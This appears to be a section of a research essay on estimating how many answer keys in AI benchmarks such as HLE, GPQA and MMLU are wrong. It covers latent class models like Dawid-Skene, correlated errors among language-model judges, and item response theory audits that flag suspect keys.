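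Models can still save reviewers work without supplying the new answers. In Brunello and colleagues' tests, a model called Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. Reviewers who started with the flagged items could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after checking about a fifth of it, compared with more than three-quarters without the flags.

### Current scores and HLE-Diamond

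The models in the Alibaba study scored between 20% and 40% on the original HLE, far below any plausible ceiling. That is no longer true of the best models. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. If the flaw rate is 26% and the match rate is 0.2, it answered 93% of the sound questions correctly and could gain at most five more points. If the match rate is 0.4, it answered 86% correctly and could gain at most ten.

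The score also makes it unlikely that all the uncertain items are flawed, as the bottom row of the ceiling table assumes. Claude Fable 5.2 would then have had to answer every sound question correctly and match 52% of the flawed keys. The simpler explanation is that many of the uncertain items are sound, though the model could have found some of the flawed keys with its tools, since HLE's questions and answers are public.

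Tools probably make a large difference on this benchmark, although the effect is hard to isolate. The top score on the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain is 54.8%, almost 20 points lower, but it may belong to a different model and the test conditions differ.

HLE-Diamond, a newer version of HLE from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, may give a clearer picture. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one attempt at each question and no tools, and another model compares their answers with the key. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%.

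The room for improvement this leaves depends on how the makers chose the 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis calls the set "refined" in its announcement but does not give the selection rule. If several experts confirmed every answer key, most of Claude Opus 5.5's 320 misses are real failures. But if the makers mainly looked for questions that models find hard, they may have concentrated wrong answer keys again, as the original model test did.

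The makers have used both approaches in HLE-Rolling, their updated version of the full benchmark. For the release of 17 September 2026, Phan and colleagues describe a year of corrections based on internal checks and outside experts' feedback, but they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Corrections raise the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, while the replacements may lower it by increasing the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A change in a model's score between versions reflects these effects as well as any change in difficulty.

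On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. The models may not know enough obscure facts. The answer keys for the knowledge questions may also be less reliable, since an expert can work through a derivation but may have to trust a single paper for a fact. Giving the models search tools would help separate these explanations. They should then find missing facts more easily, but would still lose points on most questions with wrong keys. The exceptions would be questions like the one about the glass ampule, where a search turns up the same wrong answer as the key.

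## Latent class models: estimating error rates when no answer is known to be right

Every audit so far has treated someone's verdict as the truth, whether it came from a second expert, a majority of reviewers or the adjudicators at Alibaba. A latent class model instead treats the right answer as unobserved, and estimates how often each rater is wrong from how the raters agree and disagree. The answer key can be one of the raters, so in principle the model can estimate how many of its answers are wrong even if nobody knows which ones. But the model has to assume something about how the raters' mistakes are related, and the data often can't test that assumption.

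### Two imperfect tests for tuberculosis

The method comes from medicine, where doctors usually compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig describe the temptation to treat one observer as error-free, for example by marking junior students' diagnoses against a senior clinician's. The students then seem less accurate than they are, because they lose a mark whenever they are right and the clinician is wrong. A benchmark treats the question writer as error-free in the same way.

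Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests together. Each test comes out positive or negative, so the pair sorts people into four groups. The four groups' shares add up to 1, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns: the share of people who have the disease, and each test's false positive and false negative rates. Many combinations of these would fit the data equally well.

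Their solution was to test a second population in which the disease is more or less common. This adds three numbers but only one unknown, as long as the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, which makes six numbers and six unknowns. The calculation also assumes conditional independence, which means that among people who have the disease, and among those who don't, one test is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is wrong.

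Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test. They had data on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. Using the model, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Bacterial cultures had confirmed the disease in 362 patients in the sanatorium study. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates.

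This result is better than expected given the choice of tests. Hui and Walter recommend the method for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of these tests look for a hard swelling on the arm, so both could miss a patient whose skin does not react.

The data also fit a mirror-image solution, in which the sick and the healthy swap places and both tests are usually wrong. Researchers exclude it by assuming that at least one test is better than chance.

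For a benchmark, two reviewers could serve as the tests, and two groups of questions with different flaw rates could serve as the populations. A natural split would be between questions that every model misses and all the others. However, each reviewer would have to be equally accurate on both groups, and questions that every model misses are probably also harder to review.

### Dawid and Skene's model of clinicians' errors

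Dawid and Skene (1979) published a more general model a year before Hui and Walter, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The model allows any number of raters and categories. Dawid and Skene wanted to combine several clinicians' records of the same patient when nobody knew the patient's true response. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, restate the model in modern notation and apply it to anaesthetists rating the health of patients.

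Let πₖ be the share of items whose true category is k, and let θⱼₖₗ be the chance that rater j gives the rating l when the truth is k. Each rater therefore has a table of probabilities, which shows both how often the rater is wrong and which categories the rater confuses. If yᵢⱼ is rater j's rating of item i, the likelihood of all the ratings is

∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, yᵢⱼ).

The chance that an item belongs to category k and gets the ratings it did is πₖ multiplied by each rater's chance of giving their rating to an item in that category. Since we don't know the true category, we add this up over every k, then multiply the sums across items to get the likelihood of all the ratings. Multiplying the raters' chances together is valid only if their mistakes are conditionally independent given the true category.

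There is usually no simple formula for the values of π and θ that make the likelihood largest. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds them by alternating between two easier calculations:

1. Begin with a guess about each item's true category, for example the majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate the raters' error rates. If γᵢₖ is the current probability that item i belongs to category k, then πₖ is the average of γᵢₖ over all items. The new θⱼₖₗ is the sum of γᵢₖ over the items that rater j put in category l, divided by the sum of γᵢₖ over all items.
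3. Use the error rates to improve the guesses. The new γᵢₖ is πₖ ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all categories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A rater who often disagrees with the emerging consensus gets a higher estimated error rate in step 2 and therefore less weight in step 3. This replaces a fixed voting rule, such as requiring two objections out of three, with weights estimated from the data.

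Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Pullin and colleagues add that it often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable. They use weak prior assumptions to avoid this.

### The right answer and the soundness of the question

A latent class model can estimate which answer to a benchmark question is right or whether the question is sound, neither of which is observed directly. The two estimates require different data.

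To infer the right answers, the model uses the raters' own answers to the questions. The answer key counts as another rater because it records the question writer's answers. The model estimates the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong, which is only part of the flaw rate. It has no category for questions with two defensible answers or for graders that reject correct answers.

In a latent class model of whether questions are sound, the raters have to be reviewers who mark each question as sound or flawed. The answer key can't be used as a rater because it would in effect mark every question sound, and a rater that gives every question the same mark provides no information.

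Existing data from the review of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that followed FutureHouse's audit are almost enough to fit a latent class model. At least one reviewer objected to 25% of the questions, and the fuller process upheld objections to 18%. If three equally reliable reviewers voted independently, these figures would fit either a flaw rate of 18% with careful reviewers or a flaw rate of 23% with reviewers who missed more. The share of questions that all three reviewers objected to would distinguish the two cases, because it would be about 13% in the first and 8% in the second.

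### From three agreement rates to the key's error rate

With some simplifying assumptions, the whole calculation for wrong keys fits on a few lines. Suppose each question has two options and each rater's errors are symmetric, meaning that the rater is equally accurate whichever option is right. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

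A = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 2p₁p₂ − p₁ − p₂ + 1.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = 4p₁p₂ − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is a rater's edge over a coin flip, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula turns each agreement rate into the product of two raters' edges.

One such product isn't enough to determine the key's error rate. If an expert agrees with the key on 80% of questions, the product of the expert's and the key's edges is 0.60. The key could be perfect and the expert 80% accurate, or the expert perfect and the key 80% accurate, or both about 89% accurate. If we assume only that both are better than chance, the key's error rate could be anything from 0% to 20%.

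A second expert settles it. Suppose this expert agrees with the key on 76% of questions and with the first expert on 74%. With K for the key's edge and E₁ and E₂ for the experts', the three equations are

K × E₁ = 0.60, K × E₂ = 0.52, E₁ × E₂ = 0.48.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

K² = 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.48 = 0.65.

K is therefore 0.806, and the key's accuracy is (1 + 0.806)/2, or 90.3%, so about 10% of its answers are wrong. The experts' estimated accuracies are 87% and 82%, although they would have scored only 80% and 76% against the key. Like the junior students, they would have lost some marks because of errors in the key.

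The negative root, K = −0.806, is again the mirror-image solution, in which the key is wrong on 90% of questions and both experts are usually wrong too.

The number of options matters little. With c options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, (cA − 1)/(c − 1) replaces 2A − 1, and a rater's edge becomes (cp − 1)/(c − 1). For four options, the same three agreement rates give an error rate of 9.5%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three raters are also enough when errors are asymmetric, with each rater having separate error rates for the two categories, provided that the raters are informative and conditionally independent. There are then seven unknowns, and three yes-or-no raters provide seven independent numbers.

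The model can also identify suspect keys. In this example, both experts choose the option that the key marks as wrong on 9% of the questions. Given the estimated accuracies, the key is wrong on 77% of those questions. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, these 90 questions would include about 70 of the 97 wrong keys. The other 27 would be on questions where at least one expert made the same mistake as the writer.

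The margin of error is wider when there are no trusted answers. With 200 questions, the estimate of 10% has a 95% margin of about six percentage points either way, compared with four if an infallible reviewer checked 200 answer keys. Two fallible experts would need about twice as many questions to reach the same precision.

### When the experts share a mistake

Now suppose that the two experts trained on the same textbooks. Each is exactly as accurate as before, but they tend to be wrong about the same questions, so they agree with each other 84% of the time instead of 74%. Their agreement with the key hasn't changed. The formula now gives

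K² = 0.60 × 0.52 / 0.68 = 0.459,

which makes K 0.677 and the key's error rate about 16%. Not one key has changed.

It takes few shared mistakes to do this. If the experts' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of the questions, and raising that share to 7% is enough.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts | 74% | 84% |
| True error rate of the key | 10% | 10% |
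| Estimated error rate of the key | 10% | 16% |
| Estimated accuracy of the experts | 87% and 82% | 94% and 88% |
| Questions on which both experts reject the key | 9% | 14% |
| Model's probability that the key is wrong on these | 77% | 96% |
| Actual share of these keys that are wrong | 77% | 53% |

The last two rows are the most worrying. Agreement between the experts counts as evidence of skill in the model, so it assigns a probability close to 1 that the key is wrong whenever both experts reject it. Changing every such key would replace nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

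If the experts share mistakes with the question writer, the estimated error rate is biased downward instead. Adding five percentage points to each expert's agreement with the key, while leaving their agreement with each other at 74%, lowers the estimate from 10% to 2.5%. In a specialised field, the writer and the experts may have learned from the same few sources, so the experts are likely to share mistakes both with each other and with the writer. The net bias could be in either direction.

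Three raters can't reveal shared mistakes, because some set of three accuracies nearly always fits their three agreement rates exactly. Four raters give six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so the fit can be checked. If errors are independent, the edge product for raters 1 and 2 times that for raters 3 and 4 must equal the result for any other way of pairing them. If one pair shares mistakes, the equality would fail. But if all four raters are equally accurate and every pair shares mistakes to the same degree, the equality holds even though the estimate is wrong.

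*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that act as judges. Its method allows for one source of shared error, but it misattributes any further error that all the judges share equally. According to the paper, such errors are likely among models that have the same base model, prompt template or preference training, and the method's central independence assumption can't be tested.

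*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption altogether for panels of language models, on the grounds that common training data and methods could make their errors depend on each other in any way. The data then give only a range for the error rate. In the original example, all three raters agree on 65% of the questions. If we assume only that they are right when unanimous, the key's error rate could be anything from 0% to 35%. If we assume that the majority is always right, it is 9%. The estimate of 10% is precise mostly because we assumed independence.

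### Hard questions and ambiguous ones

Experts can make correlated mistakes even if they have read none of the same books, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two experts get every question right in the easy half of a benchmark, and each gets 70% right in the hard half. Each is then 85% accurate overall. If their errors were independent across the whole benchmark, they would agree 74.5% of the time, but they actually agree 79% of the time because all their errors fall in the hard half. If 5% of the keys are wrong in each half, the formula gives an error rate of 8.6%. If the same number of wrong keys are all on hard questions, it gives 6.7%, because the key's errors now overlap with the experts' errors, which partly cancels the bias.

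GLAD, a model from 2009, tries to solve this by giving each item its own difficulty. As Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, describe it, the chance that rater j gives the right answer to item i is

1/(1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)),

where αⱼ is the rater's expertise and a larger βᵢ means an easier item. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 but only 62% of the time when β = 0.25. Once the model knows that an item is hard, it no longer needs to explain two simultaneous errors as a coincidence.

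GLAD does not cover trick questions, though. As β falls towards zero, a competent rater's accuracy falls towards 50% but never below it. If most experts share a misconception, their accuracy on that question is below 50%, and the model will label the misconception as correct. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce the patterns in real ratings. Besides difficulty, which GLAD already includes, it lets items differ in how easily raters can guess them and how well they separate good raters from poor ones. These ideas come from item response theory, which applies them to the AI models' results.

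Ambiguous questions cause a different error. Suppose the key is right on every sound question, but 10% of the questions have two equally defensible answers, and the writer and both experts each pick one at random. On those questions each pair agrees half the time, so 2A − 1 is zero there and each of the three products shrinks by 10%. The formula then gives K² = 0.9 and a key error rate of 2.6%, however accurate the experts are. This estimate corresponds to neither the true flaw rate, which is 10%, nor the error ceiling, which is 95% because a perfect solver would match half of the ambiguous keys.

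*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports the same problem in data where people classified content as safe or unsafe. Dawid and Skene's model assumes one true answer per item, so it treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. That assumption also makes it the wrong model for questions on which physicians disagree even when they have all the facts.

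### What a few trusted answers add

A small set of questions with proven answers rules out the mirror-image solution and lets us measure directly how often two experts are wrong about the same question. In the example with shared mistakes, both experts would be wrong on about 15 of 200 such questions, compared with five if their mistakes were independent.

With known error rates, even one reviewer can be enough. If a reviewer flags a share f of the questions, detects a share h of the flawed ones and wrongly flags a share b of the sound ones, then

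ρ = (f − b)/(h − b).

The imaginary HLE reviewer who caught 70% of flawed questions and wrongly rejected 10% of sound ones reported a flaw rate of 19%. The correction gives (0.19 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.15, the true rate. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same algebra to correct a language model's verdicts on which of two text generators is better, after measuring the model's error rates on examples that people have judged.

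The trusted questions have to resemble the others, but questions with provable answers are likely to be the clearest ones in a benchmark, and experts may share far fewer misconceptions about them than about a disputed finding in biology. Trusted answers are also hard to obtain. If experts can establish the truth for 200 randomly chosen questions, they can count the wrong keys among them, and the latent class model only adds some precision.

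Some researchers rely on such outside information without emphasizing it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used two language models to label about 35,000 code comments, then combined the labels with Dawid and Skene's method. One of the labels had six categories, so the two raters yield 35 independent frequencies, while the full Dawid-Skene model has 65 unknowns. Agreement between the language models can't determine their error rates, so the result must depend on something else, such as the 500 comments labeled by hand or the algorithm's starting values.

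### Tests with language models as raters

Language models are much cheaper than experts, and in the last few years researchers have fitted latent class models to the judgments of language models. Gao and colleagues applied a version of Dawid and Skene's model to six datasets of stories, summaries and answers to instructions. They found that it made estimates of which text generator was better agree more closely with people's preferences.

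*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) is a more theoretical study of what such judgments can reveal, even with unlimited data. It represents each judge and each tested model as points in a geometric figure, which is a line segment when the judge can only pass or fail an answer. One end is the judge's pass rate for wrong answers, the other is its pass rate for right ones, and each tested model lies in between. Better models lie closer to the second end, so their order along the line is their true ranking, even if nobody knows where the ends are. This requires the judge to be better than chance and equally accurate for every model it judges.

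The theorem guarantees only the ranking of the models, not their scores. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% will then get pass rates of 66% and 78%. A perfect judge would give the same pass rates to models with true accuracies of 66% and 78%. A flaw rate is an amount, like these scores, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that we can recover it. With three or more grades, even the ranking may be impossible to recover, because different assumptions about which grades the judge confuses can reverse it.

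Vossler and colleagues tested their method on five benchmarks. On three of them, including GPQA, two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, judged the answers of 19 models without seeing the answer key. The method allows for uncertainty about how good the judges are. Its 95% intervals for GPQA contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that allow only for sampling error. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the figures were 74% and 37%. The method estimated uncertainty better, but its GPQA rankings were only about as accurate as those from averaging the two judges. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.916 with the true ranking, compared with 0.922 for averaging. The "true" ranking for GPQA came from the answer key, so the experiment could not test whether the key was right.

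*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) looks at small datasets. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model has a table of 25 probabilities for each judge, and with only 50 items, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations. AGORA instead describes each judge with five numbers. One measures how closely the judge's ratings follow an item's underlying quality, and the other four mark where the judge draws the lines between grades. Ahn compared the two methods using five language models as judges of summaries, dialogue and translations that people had also rated. The table shows the correlation between each method's ranking of the items and the human ranking.

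| Dataset | Items | Average of judges | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.556 |
| | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

AGORA is ahead in every comparison, but only slightly on the full datasets. Its lead over Dawid and Skene's model is larger with 50 items. At that size, it also beat their model in 83% to 100% of 30 other randomly chosen panels of five judges, depending on the dataset. An audit of a few hundred benchmark questions would have the same shortage of data, though it would need smaller tables because each key is either right or wrong.

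Ahn also added up to eight judges who rated at random. AGORA's accuracy hardly changed, while that of Dawid and Skene's model fell from 0.533 to 0.469 on SummEval. AGORA is therefore robust to this kind of noise, but random judges don't agree with one another, so the test gives little evidence of how it performs when judges confidently make the same mistake. Ahn leaves models of dependence between judges to future work.

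Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a latent class model to repeated judgments and allows them to be correlated within an item, but a model that misreads a question the same way every time will still look both consistent and correct. The paper's benchmark test defines the hidden truth as whether a response agrees with the reference answer, so a wrong reference answer would count as true.

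### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The other had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

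Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers, because the leaderboards treat the keys as right and about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are flawed. Suppose two strong models are both marked wrong on the same five questions in a hundred, and on three of those the key is wrong and both models gave the correct answer. They will agree on at least 60% of these "errors", even if they never give the same wrong answer. This could help explain why accurate models seem to have more similar errors. It can't fully explain the agreement between weaker models, which get far more questions wrong than the benchmark has flawed keys.

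Correlated errors can have a large effect on a latent class model's estimates. Suppose two AI models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, and the key is wrong 5% of the time. If the AI models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If both are instead wrong on 12%, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the formula puts the key's error rate at almost 15%.

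*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and HLE. Excess agreement on wrong answers averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. The definition of chance already allows for wrong options that attract most models, which is sensible for finding out which models are alike. But agreement on those options also distorts a latent class model's estimates, so the relevant figure must be higher.

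Other fields show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Taken at face value, this means that averaging the three models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Part of any such correlation comes from the events, however, since a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

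### No flaw rate yet for an expert-written benchmark

No one seems to have published a latent class estimate of the flaw rate of any expert-written benchmark. The closest case is *VGGSounder* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise what they see and hear in video clips. It used Dawid and Skene's model to combine many annotators' judgments about whether a label applied to the sound or the picture. It anchored the model on a trusted subset with five independent annotations per clip, and gave its creators' own expert annotations a strong prior weight. Its aim was to produce better labels rather than to estimate a flaw rate. Its labels also take less expertise to check, since most people can tell whether a clip contains a barking dog but could not judge a question about Kraus operators.

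GPQA has almost the right design for a first attempt, since every question has a key and answers from two validators. The validators matched the key 65% of the time. If each validator matched it at that rate, and errors in the key and in the two validators' answers are independent, the estimated share of wrong keys depends on how often the validators chose the same option. The estimate would be about 6% if they agreed on 50% of questions, 12% if they agreed on 55%, and 16% if they agreed on 60%. But writers could revise a question after reading the first validator's comments, so the key is not independent of that validator's answer, and the two validators may have answered different versions.

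A cleaner study would have two new experts answer the final version of each question without seeing the key or each other's answers. At GPQA's rate of about $25 for a 15-minute check, checking 800 questions twice would cost about $40,000. With agreement rates like those in the worked example, the margin of error would be plus or minus three points. Choosing experts who trained in different places would make shared mistakes less likely, and including questions with proven answers would show how many shared mistakes remained. The experts should also be able to mark a question as ambiguous instead of choosing an answer. Otherwise, the model will count some ambiguous questions as wrong keys and miss the rest.

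## Item response theory: finding wrong keys from the pattern of model answers

Asking experts to answer every question again is expensive, but AI models have already answered most benchmarks many times, and their answers can help identify wrong keys. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should match the key more often than models that do badly. If the strong models match it less often than the weak ones, the key is suspect.

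*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU. On question 496, a model's success closely followed its performance on the rest of the test, with a discrimination index of 0.84. On questions 55 and 374, the index was near zero or negative, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them.

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, turns this clue into a statistical model. It can rank thousands of questions by how suspicious they look before anyone reads them. Estimating a flaw rate from that ranking is harder, because many flawed questions produce normal-looking results.

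### Four numbers for each question

The four-parameter logistic model gives the chance that an AI model matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The AI model's ability is θ. The other four letters describe the question:

| Parameter | Meaning | Sound question | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, a | How sharply the chance changes with ability | 2 | 2 |
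| Difficulty, b | The ability at which the chance is halfway between c and d | 0 | 0 |
| Lower asymptote, c | The chance for a very weak model | 25% | 25% |
| Upper asymptote, d | The chance for an arbitrarily strong model | 100% | 0% |

With these example values, models of ability −2, 0 and 2 match the sound question's key 26%, 63% and 99% of the time. They match the wrong key 25%, 13% and less than 1% of the time. Weak models guess on both questions, so only the stronger models' answers help distinguish a wrong key from a sound one.

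Simpler versions of the model fix d at 1, which assumes that a strong enough solver always gets the point. Psychologists added d to allow for careless slips by able people. For a benchmark, d is more usefully read as the chance that a perfect solver matches the key, which is 1 for a sound question and can be lower for a flawed one. If we knew d for every question, the average would be the benchmark's error ceiling. But no tested model is arbitrarily strong, so we always have to extrapolate d from the best models available.

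The method has to estimate each model's ability θ from the same data, using how often the model agrees with the keys, so it works only if most of the keys are right. If most were wrong, the weakest models would look strongest and the sound questions would look suspicious, as in the mirror-image solution of a latent class model.

### Estimating ability before judging the keys

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, published in May 2026 by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer, applies this model to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests with factual answers: 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. The other four, which supply about 70% of the items, give a model a prompt with two or more candidate responses and test whether it picks the one that the benchmark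 counts as best.

The panel consisted of 114 models from 2023 to 2026, ranging from a very small open model to leading commercial ones. Six were reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. Land and Bikel left out near-duplicates, so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation above 0.78. The analysis then had four steps:

1. Remove items that cannot separate strong models from weak ones. On 137 items, the most common answer was invalid or tied with another, and on 1,685 every generative model gave the same answer. This left 19,164.
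2. Set aside the most suspicious items for the moment. The researchers kept 16,300 items on which success had a correlation above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset.
3. Estimate every model's ability from these 16,300 items, with d fixed at 1 and c fixed at the chance of a lucky guess.
4. Hold the abilities fixed and fit a, b, c and d separately for each of the 19,164 items.

Fitting everything at once would mean estimating about 80,000 parameters, and the algorithm could easily settle on a poor solution. Setting suspicious items aside also keeps most wrong keys from distorting the ability estimates that the last step uses to check those keys.

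### Forcing the upper asymptote to 1 and to 0

Ranking items by their fitted d, lowest first, is a poor way to find wrong keys. More than 12,000 items had a d above 0.999 and 151 had a d below 0.001, so d barely separates the items within each group. The algorithm can also stop at a local optimum, which gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the results. Their score is

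Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive score means that the results fit better if strong models eventually stop matching the key.

Here is a made-up example with 120 models in three groups of 40, whose abilities are −1, 0 and 1:

| Group | Models that match the key | Best curve with d = 1 | Best curve with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 (25%) | 15% | 25% |
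| Middling | 6 (15%) | 15% | 15% |
| Strong | 2 (5%) | 15% | 5% |

A curve that must end at 1 can never fall, so its best fit here stays flat at 15% and rises somewhere beyond the strongest group. A curve that ends at 0 fits the three groups exactly, with c = 0.30, a = 1.61 and b = 0. The average log-likelihoods are −0.423 for d = 1 and −0.395 for d = 0, so Δℓ is 0.028. Over 120 models, this difference makes the results about 30 times as likely under the falling curve as under the flat one. If the weak and strong groups swapped results, Δℓ would be negative.

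The comparison is better at detecting wrong keys than ambiguous questions. Suppose a four-option question has two equally defensible answers. Weak models match the key a quarter of the time by guessing, and strong models match it half the time because they choose between the two good options. The match rate rises with ability, so the question looks sound. The comparison catches such a question only if strong models mostly choose the defensible answer that is not in the key.

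### 95% precision, with a language model as the judge

A positive score flagged 874 items. Land and Bikel could not have people review about 20,000 items to find out how many were really flawed, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge each one. They gave it the item, with arguments from up to three strong models for the keyed answer and up to three for the main alternative, and it classified the item as mislabelled, correct, subjective or uncertain.

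By these verdicts, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The table compares the forced fits with other ways of ranking the items. The first two columns leave subjective items out of the ranking, while the last counts them as flawed.

| Ranking by | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fits (Δℓ) | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% | 79% |
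| A classifier trained on the verdicts | 93% | 90% | 74% |
| Low fitted d | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% | 67% |
| GLAD, the latent class model with item difficulty | 94% | 81.5% | 68% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 66% |

Among the 874 top-ranked items, the forced fits found only about 21 more flawed items than counting how many of the ten best models rejected the key. That count therefore contains most of the information. The full model mainly improves the order at the top of the list and avoids the arbitrary choice of ten models.

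Some of the confirmed errors are easy to check. One GSM8K question asks how many apples Marin and his neighbour eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which is not among the options. Another question asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along a curved path. The distance is 209.1 metres, as in the original calculus textbook, but MMLU-Pro's makers changed the key to 198.7 when they turned the problem into a ten-option question. JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, then copied the wrong key.

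The percentages are less certain than these examples because the test and the judge are not independent. The test flags items on which strong models reject the key, and then GPT-5.4, another strong model and one of the 114 on the panel, reads their arguments and decides whether they or the key is right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but as the judge it would still approve a mistake that most strong models share. Kim and colleagues found on MMLU that different models often choose the same wrong option.

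Land and Bikel manually checked every item with a score above 0.05, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes judged a key correct when "subjective" would have been a fairer verdict. This suggests that the verdicts on the most suspicious items are broadly right, at least where a non-specialist can judge the answer.

### The six flagged GPQA questions

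Nobody made that judgement for GPQA, the only expert-written science test in the study, because Land and Bikel thought its questions too specialised for reliable checking. They treated every key as correct, so the six questions with positive scores (3.6% of the 165) all count as false alarms in the reported precision.

They may not be. One of the six asks which problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The key lists two problems, and the leading alternative adds a third. Geneticists probably wouldn't all agree on the answer. Another asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The key is about 12.6 and the leading alternative is about 3.9, so an astronomer could settle it with a calculation.

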